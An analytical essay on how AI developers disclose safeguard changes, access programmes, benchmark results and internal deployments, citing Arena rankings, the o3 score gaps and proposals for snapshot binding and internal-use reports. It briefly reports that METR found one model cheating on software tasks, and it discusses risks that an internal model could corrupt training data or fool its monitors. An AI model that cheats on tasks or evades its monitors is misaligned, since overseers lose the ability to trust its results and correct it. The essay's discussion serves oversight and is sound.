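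The September card has a similar problem. Anthropic writes in the introduction that Mythos 5.1 relaxes certain safeguards for vetted users, which fits what customers receive. A page later, it writes that the model "has no safeguards", which fits what Anthropic tested. Press coverage reflects the confusion. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reported that Mythos 5.2 lacks Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, described its safeguards as more permissive, which is probably more accurate.

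Fable's safeguards also changed while its name stayed the same. Two days after the June launch, Anthropic changed how Fable 5 handled requests about developing frontier AI and recorded the change in the system card. It introduced the new classifier in July. A later update, listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, made the biology safeguards less likely to block harmless questions. Anthropic announced all of these changes, but by September it had used the name "Fable 5" for at least four sets of safeguards.

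In June, Anthropic stressed its requirement that all traffic on models of this class be stored for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. In September, it let eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system was ready, in which customers would store the data themselves. Those customers had good privacy reasons to want this, but the change temporarily removed one of the model's original defences for them, and the launch post gave no estimate of how much harder misuse would be to detect.

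Access to Mythos widened slowly. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly. The first life scientists had joined through a programme Anthropic developed with the US government, and security users were to follow. Many more customers could use the model indirectly through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through "recently expanded" programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

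### Access programmes for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. People who verify their identity, and companies that apply for their teams, face fewer blocks when they use OpenAI's models for defensive security work. At this level of access, OpenAI changes only the safeguards, so the base model's system card is a good guide to what the model can do.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and described the model as a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive with security work. OpenAI also promoted its ability to analyse compiled software without the source code. Because the model was more permissive, OpenAI first gave access to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

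OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate system card for GPT-5.4-Cyber. There is a reasonable case for relying on the GPT-5.4 card, since OpenAI had already rated that model "High" for cybersecurity and a version that refuses less isn't necessarily more capable. But refusals were among GPT-5.4's protections, and OpenAI deliberately weakened them in the new version. Training for new kinds of security work could also have made the new version more capable, and outsiders can't tell whether it became more willing to help in other areas, such as biology. A short supplement reporting the same tests on both versions would have addressed most of these concerns without revealing anything useful to attackers.

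Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program adjusts a model's safeguards instead of using a specially trained model. In September, it gave verified defenders access to certain Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos, with reduced cyber safeguards. In October, Anthropic reorganised the programme into three tiers, one of them for Glasswing members. Each model's weights are the same in every tier, so results from testing it without safeguards apply to all three. Disclosure is harder for permissions, because each tier can have different ones for each model. A customer or regulator cannot learn what a particular tier permits from a single column of results marked "safeguards off". Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview had a better format for this, with a separate rule for each kind of cyber activity.

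Both companies replace some technical safeguards with vetting, which is sensible if the vetting works. Professional defenders need to do many of the things that classifiers block, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. But readers learn little about the vetting from a system card that measures the classifiers. Anthropic published the number of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards and the number that succeeded. Neither company seems to have published similar figures for its access programme, such as how many applicants it rejected, or how often someone stole or misused a verified account.

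In the June card's assessment of biological risk, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged that the model fell short of the company's higher threshold for novel weapons, but much less clearly than earlier models had. Anthropic therefore put new classifiers on Fable 5 and vetted anyone who received the model without them. The classifier results don't apply to the vetted group, so for them the low risk rating depends on whom Anthropic lets in and how closely it watches them.

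### Government versions

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 as a set of models only for US national security customers, some of whom were already using them. Anthropic said the models refuse less often when handling classified information and are better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, at languages important to national security, and at interpreting cybersecurity data. It did not name the public models they were based on or explain how it had changed them. The range of improvements suggests further training, but new instructions and different safeguards could account for some of them.

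Anthropic said that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. It does not seem to have published a separate system card for Claude Gov, so outsiders don't know the results. These can differ from the standard model's results, since a model that refuses less must respond differently to at least some requests. The rules of use can also differ. Since 2024, Anthropic has allowed selected agencies some exceptions to its usage policy, such as for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence.

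The need to protect classified material justifies withholding the agencies' tasks and perhaps their names, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding the identity of the base model, the kind of customisation, or the results of standard tests on subjects such as biological weapons and deception. Anthropic publishes those results for the models everyone else uses.

In its June 2026 card, Anthropic later considered whether a misaligned model could undermine decisions in a major government. It expected the model to behave much the same in government settings, based on a few "very lightweight assessments". It also admitted that its "limited visibility into government use" made realistic testing harder, and that it might therefore miss hidden behaviour planted by an outside attacker. The passage is about government use of Anthropic's models in general and does not mention Claude Gov. But if Anthropic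 is unsure how far its tests of a standard model apply inside government, it has even less reason to assume that they apply to a customised one.

### Two versions of Deep Think

On 21 July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers.

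Google had further trained a version of Gemini on multi-step reasoning and proofs, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. The model could also spend hours on its answers. Google disclosed this when it announced the result, so readers could see that the score belonged to a specially prepared system rather than the Gemini they could use.

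On 1 August, Google gave the gold-medal olympiad version to a small group of mathematicians and academics. Subscribers to its most expensive plan, at about $250 a month, got a faster variant for everyday use. Google said this variant had reached only bronze-medal standard on the same problems in its internal tests.

Google also published a model card for the subscriber version, in which it said the model had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its June report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had reported such a warning only for cyberattacks. Customisation can therefore change a safety finding as well as a mathematics score, and Google would have missed this finding if it had relied on the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

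The olympiad version, which was better at mathematics, had no safety document of its own. Google could argue that letting a few mathematicians use it posed little risk, which is fair, although that argument rests on who the users are and not on any test. Google could also argue that the two versions were closely related, but this is weaker because the olympiad version could think for much longer, and Google published no safety results at that level of effort.

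## Is the model that was tested the model that people use?

Google's olympiad score in July 2025 came from a specially prepared system, as Google said at the time. Even with an ordinary release, a published score can come from a snapshot, settings or safeguards that differ from those customers get under the same name.

### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December 2024, almost four months before it released a model under that name. The announcement became famous for o3's results on two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that are easy for people but had been hard for AI systems. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each.

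The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the puzzles, tested the preview on 100 unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% when the model produced 6 samples per task and 87.5% when it produced 1,024. The second setting used about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize later estimated that it cost $4,560 per task, compared with $26 for the first. ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and that nobody had yet tested a version without that training.

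OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and outsiders could then run it themselves.

| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, lower setting | 75.7% | 41% ("low") |
| ARC-AGI-1, higher setting | 87.5% | 53% ("medium") |
| FrontierMath | 25.2%, from OpenAI | About 10%, from Epoch AI |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the released model's "low" setting was not the same as the preview's lower setting. The released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles at its "high" setting, and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize refused to rank that result because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first.

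ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports, mostly from OpenAI's description, that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could interpret images, which the preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the puzzles, though its training data probably included some that were online. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and outsiders could not measure how much each one mattered.

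The explanation for the FrontierMath gap is even less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports OpenAI's December score of 25.2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published a result of about 10% on 18 April. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power. OpenAI and Epoch also used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's set and 290 in Epoch's.

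Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher level of performance. So OpenAI had published a figure close to what customers eventually got, but the headlines used the higher one.

Neither o3 score is comparable with current FrontierMath scores, because Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which the public learned only on the day OpenAI announced o3.

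ARC Prize handled the change well. It began calling the December model "o3-preview" and added a dated note to the top of its original post explaining that OpenAI had released a different model. OpenAI could have avoided much of the confusion by using separate names from the start.

### Testing under code names

Sometimes the public tests a model without knowing which model it is. The best-known place for this is Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* programme, a website that was formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a skill value β and assumes that

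P(A beats B) = e^β(A) / (e^β(A) + e^β(B)).

Arena finds the skill values that best fit all the votes and converts them to a more readable scale. On that scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them, not counting ties.

Developers can enter unreleased models under code names. By October 2026, Arena's rules for this were as follows:

1. Arena adds the model under a unique anonymous label.
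2. Visitors vote on its answers until the score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it.
3. Arena gives the developer the results privately, and also shares conversations to help the developer improve its models.
4. Arena removes the model from the site.

The rules don't require the developer to reveal which label was its own or to publish the score. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, allowed the site to release data on models that had never reached the public leaderboard, but only with the label "anonymous". If the developer never releases the model, the people who tested it may never learn what it was.

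Enthusiasts try to guess the identity of models tested anonymously. In late 2024, TestingCatalog's *Experimental AI models from OpenAI and Google flood lmarena* linked "Secret Chatbot" to Google's Gemini and "Anonymous Chatbot" to OpenAI, which had used that name before. The writer could not tell whether "Anonymous Chatbot" was a minor update or something more advanced.

OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one API, also lists unreleased models under code names. Its users learn that the company behind the model will record their prompts, but not which company it is. In April 2025 they tried two such models, "Quasar Alpha" and "Optimus Alpha". When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 a few days later, OpenRouter disclosed that both had been early versions of it. OpenAI declined to publish a system card for GPT-4.1.

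Arena hides every model's name during a vote, released or not, which makes sense because people may favour a brand they like. Since names are already hidden during voting, a code name mainly protects the developer's launch plans, which is a legitimate commercial interest. But it leaves testers less informed than in almost any other early stage, because they don't know the developer, the model, its safeguards or how it performed.

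### Llama 4 Maverick

Private testing can mislead people who never took part in it. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download. Meta's launch post said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, which was enough for second place. Meta had not released that version, so people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that earned the score.

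Meta had partly disclosed this. Its post included the words "experimental chat version", and the leaderboard entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the leaderboard site did not expressly forbid customised versions. But Meta did not explain that the score did not apply to the model it was giving away. When The Verge asked, Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

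Within days, LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. It promised to change its rules and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers in these contests were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable version, which came 32nd, according to a user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That version ranked below several models that had been out for months.

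### The Leaderboard Illusion

The Maverick episode concerned one visible model, but later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it was part of a wider problem. They combined several sources of data on about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a random sample of about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to find models under code names.

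"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Meta published the score of only one of the 27. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March. The paper reports that no private variants from academic laboratories were found.

Choosing the best of many scores pushes the published number up even if every variant is equally good. Each score contains some random error, because it rests on a limited number of votes. If a developer enters N variants and publishes only the highest score, then on average

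E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k],

where β̂_k is the measured skill of any single variant. The developer tends to pick a variant that was lucky as well as good. The Bradley–Terry method assumes an unbiased sample of results, and this selection breaks that assumption.

The size of the effect is much harder to establish. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but in another part they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The first result therefore requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the two results can't come from the same assumptions.

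In its reply, Arena made a related objection that the authors had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and so had largely determined the result. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in after release.

Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on the real site. In the first, they entered two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score. In the second, two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

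New votes correct for luck, as Arena says, but they don't lower the score of a variant that really is better at pleasing Arena's voters. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that optimising for "millions of people's preferences" is a positive thing, and sometimes it is. But the experimental Maverick probably owed its score to this kind of optimisation, and people who downloaded the other version did not benefit from it.

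The two sides also disagreed about fairness.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who could test privately | A few preferred companies, under an unstated policy | Any developer, capacity permitting, under a policy public since March 2024 |
| Who received the data | 20.4% went to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google; 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models combined | Open models as a whole had 40.9% |
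| Benefit of training on Arena data | Win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% | That test has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it says little about the real leaderboard |
| Removal of models | 205 of 243 removed, but only 47 officially listed | Promised to mark retired models clearly |

The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding them to the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena's rules may have formally let every developer test privately, but a developer that didn't know it could enter 27 variants was still at a disadvantage. Several of the authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

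### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena did neither. Its 2026 rules let developers test multiple variants before release if capacity allows, and the results remain private.

Arena did make other changes. It now keeps a public list of retired models. If a model first appeared on the site anonymously, Arena also marks its score as preliminary until "enough" new votes arrive after release. Arena's 2025 proposal applied this rule only to developers that tested more than 10 variants at once, but it set the threshold at 2,000 new votes.

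The most useful change addresses the Maverick problem. A developer can have a score on the leaderboard shortly before general release only if it first confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release and publicly promises to release it within two weeks. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. Under these conditions, Meta could not have kept a score for a model it never released. The conditions were already in the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

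The April rules also said that a developer "may choose a system prompt for configuration" when Arena tested a public model, so a ranked model could have had instructions that the version ordinary customers used did not. That sentence is missing from the later version of the rules. Arena may have ended the practice or only stopped describing it.

### Can outsiders match a model to its evaluation?

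The model people use can also diverge from the tested one after release, often through an alias, a name that the developer can redirect to a new snapshot at any time. In March 2025, Willison called one such alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, "risky to build software against" because it tended to change without warning.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tried to measure how well developers disclose such changes. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August, covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API. It has 29 questions about version names, records of changes, differences between chatbots and APIs, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducible results, and support for outside monitoring. On average, the companies scored 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%.

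| Developer | Points | Share of applicable maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

Cohere has fewer points than OpenAI but a higher percentage, because Abraham and Bucknall left out the chatbot questions when scoring companies that had no comparable chatbot.

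They also scored seven hosts, which are services that run models for customers, on four separate questions. Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each got three points out of four, and Fireworks AI got two.

Developers publish a lot about safety, but hardly anything that connects that information to the model customers are using.

| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
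|---|---|
| Model names with versions or dates | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Comparisons of safety between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| A way to match a served response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

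Chatbot users know even less than API customers about which model they are using. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was running.

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Its API offers a dated snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI does not state in the card which snapshot produced the scores. An outsider who gets a worse result can't tell whether OpenAI's test was too easy, the model has changed, or the two tests used different snapshots.

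Abraham and Bucknall use the term "snapshot binding" for the missing connection between the model that was tested and the model that people use. A developer provides it by naming a fixed snapshot in the safety evaluation that customers can also request through the API. OpenAI could have done this for GPT-5 by adding one line to the system card. Anthropic came closest, because its newer model names refer to fixed snapshots, and it wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had tested the final released snapshot. But some of its results for dangerous abilities were the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards.

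Even with binding, outsiders must rely on the developer's word. An API response can include a snapshot name, but the developer supplies that name, and nothing public proves that the weights, instructions and classifiers are the ones it tested. Abraham and Bucknall cite Replicate as evidence that something better is possible. Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash, the kind of digital fingerprint Anthropic used for its undisclosed software flaws. A tester can record the hash and request exactly that version later.

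This is an improvement, but it proves less than Abraham and Bucknall suggest, because the tester must still trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. Companies with secret weights and several layers of safeguards would find full proof harder to provide, so the zero in the table partly reflects a demanding test. That difficulty doesn't excuse their failure to name the snapshot.

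Companies that host models add further differences between the model that was tested and the one people use. Azure applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. The numerical precision at which a model runs can also affect its answers. Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model, but Groq does not disclose it for one of the same models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days.

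Outsiders could check some of this by running their own tests, but the terms of service often discourage them. Six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking or have broader rules against competing products, which might also cover it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage on the scorecard, explicitly bans benchmarking.

One person assigned all the scores. To reduce errors, Abraham and Bucknall linked each score to evidence, with more than 270 entries, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. No second person scored the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two people would disagree. This seems to matter. For example, the text says four developers document changes in a version's behaviour, but the score beside it says three. A gap of a point or two between companies therefore means little. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall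 searched specifically for counterexamples. They also stress that a low score shows a lack of public information, not misconduct.

### When should a change require new disclosure?

If developers reported every adjustment in full, they would bury the important ones. Current rules tend to refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without explaining how to recognise them. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

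- **Capability:** the developer repeats its full evaluation if a change moves benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses, or introduces a new dangerous ability.
- **Drift:** the developer updates its documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a set threshold.
- **Component:** the developer records the change publicly within a fixed period if it alters a part of the system such as the instructions, classifiers, tools, computing budget or the rules that decide which model answers.

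The component trigger is probably the most practical, because a developer knows when it has replaced a classifier and doesn't need to agree on a threshold with anyone. It would cover changes that don't change the weights, such as the safeguards Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July. A developer could publish the date and kind of change without giving details of a new classifier, which it could reasonably object would help attackers.

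The other two triggers depend on the choice of tests. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and they accept that developers might keep a model's behavior steady on the chosen prompts while it changed on others. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would help. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who run benchmarks in good faith, since a duty to disclose changes is hard to enforce if nobody is allowed to check for undisclosed ones.

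### GPT-5.6 in August 2026

OpenAI made a fairly well-documented change on 6 August 2026, when it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. Customers kept the July versions in Codex and in a part of ChatGPT called Work. The two names therefore referred to four models, and someone could use both versions of Sol on the same day.

OpenAI explained this at the start of a 28-page supplement, *GPT-5.6 – August Updates*, and labelled the versions by month. OpenAI repeated many, but not all, of its tests.

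| Area | What OpenAI did for the August versions |
|---|---|
| Harmful content, mental health, jailbreaks | New tests, at the lowest reasoning setting |
| Users under 18 | New tests, of a kind it had not published before |
| Medical answers and factual errors | New tests |
| Biology | New tests at the highest reasoning setting, with one left out |
| Cybersecurity | Tests on "near-final" versions |
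| Ability to improve AI systems | No new tests; relied on similarity to July |
| Safeguards around the model | Carried over from July, with new tests of refusals |
| External evaluations | No new results |

OpenAI's choice of settings was sensible. It tested everyday safety with little reasoning because most people use the models that way in ChatGPT, and it used maximum reasoning to test the limits of the models' capabilities.

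Repeating the safety tests was worthwhile because some results got worse. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the latest version of the model it replaced. Sol also did worse on gore and sexual content. OpenAI had chosen difficult cases. It said trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and it promised to investigate the difference. Without new tests, readers might have assumed Sol was at least as safe as the older model in these areas.

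OpenAI's reasons for leaving tests out vary in quality. It skipped a biology test on predicting whether modified viral shells would work. A "Critical" rating requires reaching the threshold on a majority of three tests, and Sol had already fallen short on the other two, so the third could not change the rating. That reasoning is sound, but July's Sol had come closest to the threshold on the skipped test, scoring 0.529 against 0.600, so a new score would have been more informative than the other two.

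OpenAI said it had added no training designed to improve hacking skills between the near-final versions and the final ones, so the cybersecurity results are probably a good guide to the final models. But OpenAI labelled the results "August" in its tables and mentioned only in the introductory paragraph that they came from slightly earlier snapshots. Its case for skipping the self-improvement tests was the weakest. It wrote that August's Sol had similar abilities to July's on "several intelligence evaluations", without identifying them there.

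This was not a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because OpenAI named the versions and gave a date. But OpenAI did not tie the results to a snapshot, since customers cannot request "August" by name through the API. The supplement also contains no new work from the outside testers who examined Sol before July. METR's finding that Sol cheated on software tasks and the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks both come from tests of the earlier version. OpenAI did not report whether either still applied to the version in ChatGPT.

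## What is disclosed about models before any announced release?

Before a developer announces a model, outsiders normally have nothing to test and no document to read, unlike ChatGPT users when OpenAI changed its models in August. Yet the developer's staff may already depend on the model for important work, and a few outsiders may be using it too. In the autumn of 2026, the public learned about several such models from mathematical proofs and from press reports of a cancelled launch. Companies also published statistics on how much of their own research was done by AI.

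### Why internal use matters to outsiders

Developers use AI models to build other AI models. A model available only to staff may write code for training its successor, produce some of the training data, and test the successor. If the older model has a hidden fault, or someone has tampered with it, it could skew safety research, leave exploitable flaws in the code, or corrupt the data. These problems could then affect the public through a later model, whose system card might include tests that the faulty model helped run.

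*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) adds two other risks. Someone could steal a powerful model whose abilities no outsider has measured, or a few insiders could misuse it with nobody outside watching.

This kind of use is already routine. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. They also cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of the model's development, with an average fourfold productivity gain. Both companies deserve some credit for disclosing this, but they did so when they announced the models, after the work was done.

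### A proposal for regular reports

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally. The questions fall into four categories, each with its own secrecy concerns.

| Category | Example of a question | What a developer may fear | Suggested answer to the fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, for example in cyberattacks? | Competitors learn its research strategy, or speed up their own work in response | Tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish only broad figures on computing power |
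| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Revealing private working methods; bad publicity | Publish a general description and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Has the developer tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | Showing attackers, or a misaligned model, where the defences are weak | Redact the public version and send the rest through secure channels |
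| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, such as a model changing its own weights? | Exposing weak internal rules | Let outsiders review the rules in confidence |

For security, Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch particular violations. A general description of the training methods rarely helps an attacker, but a detailed description of one classifier might. They therefore want a summary for the public and a fuller report for regulators or independent evaluators such as METR. They point out that auditors in other industries already handle confidential documents this way.

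That answers the worry about trade secrets well, especially as developers already publish similar information when it suits them. It answers the worry about embarrassment less well. Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator who reads the private version may still dislike what it describes, and that a company may examine itself less closely if it has to report whatever it finds. Confidential reviews would reduce that temptation but leave the public knowing little more than before.

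The reports would come out every 90 days, or sooner if a developer significantly changed how it used its internal models. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to an extra section in each system card, because system cards are tied to releases and a company's research continues between releases. They don't define a "significant change", but they mention a promising test from other researchers. Under that test, a developer would update its report whenever something undermined its published safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If little had changed in a quarter, a short report would be enough.

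For companies that find 15 questions too many, they would put four first:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' abilities differ from public ones
- what safety measures apply to internal models
- how much of the training process human experts review

The list has some surprising gaps. It covers how staff report incidents but not which incidents have happened, although Charnock and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that this information would help. They also considered asking how long each internal deployment had been running, but decided it mattered less. Without this information, a reader can't work out how long a developer knew about a model before anyone else did.

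A bigger problem is that outsiders would struggle to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could count against them later. But the record deters them only if someone later learns the truth, which is hard when the model is never released. Giving outsiders access to the models would help more. In May 2026, METR published a risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each let it examine their most capable internal models.

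### Which models count as internal?

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers write a system card before they deploy a model internally. They would give the card to at least the staff allowed to use the model and selected government bodies. They would also share their internal rules on who may use the model, when and how.

Their timing is better for a new model. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, so a report due every 90 days could have missed that whole period unless Anthropic had treated the new model as a significant change. The 90-day report is better for covering new uses that staff find later, when the model already has a card.

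The two groups also define internal deployment differently. Stix and colleagues use the term for a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues use it for any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, whether or not customers can also use the model. These tasks include AI research, machine-learning engineering, producing training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the company's core systems.

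Charnock and colleagues changed the definition because most of the risks don't depend on whether the public has the model. A model that can corrupt training data can still do so after its launch. Under the exclusive definition, a duty to report on internal use would end on launch day, even if staff were relying on the model more than ever. Charnock and colleagues prefer to call a model that only the developer has an "unreleased model", and they accept that such models carry some risks of their own. For example, it is especially hard for outsiders to judge what these models can do, and therefore how much harm a theft could cause.

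The broader definition is more useful for overseeing AI research, but the definition depends on what the model is doing. A model that a company used only to prove theorems would not be doing a privileged task. Charnock and colleagues are probably right to expect that a developer will nearly always use an exclusive model for privileged work as well. Still, unreleased models became visible in autumn 2026 through mathematics.

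### Three results from unreleased models

Earlier in the year, the newsletter post *AI #162: Visions of Mythos* reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved three more problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It noted that Anthropic had so far chosen not to show off what its unreleased models could do. By October, one of Anthropic's unreleased models had also produced a major result.

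#### 3SUM

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that solving it requires time that grows roughly with the square of the list's length, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. On 5 October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026). Their method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. They also refuted a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

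In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two authors then simplified and strengthened. Other specialists can read the paper and follow the argument, but the phrase "an internal Anthropic model" could describe anything from a finished product awaiting launch to an experiment that Anthropic will never sell.

#### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

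A month later, an outside company announced a result from an unreleased model. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup that uses AI for science, proved a conjecture about quantum computing posed by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), published on 6 November, credits a research system that PSI built, "running a non-public Anthropic model".

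The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of one input measures how much the value changes when that input flips: the change is squared, then averaged over all possible inputs. For a polynomial f of degree d, the theorem guarantees that at least one input has an influence of at least

(Var(f) / d)^c,

where Var(f) measures how much the value varies and c is a fixed number. This matters because a polynomial can describe how likely a quantum computer is to answer "yes". An ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential input until the answer is nearly settled. On yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer therefore can't get by with exponentially fewer reads. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, points out that the theorem limits how often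 a computer reads its data, and does not limit its total computing time.

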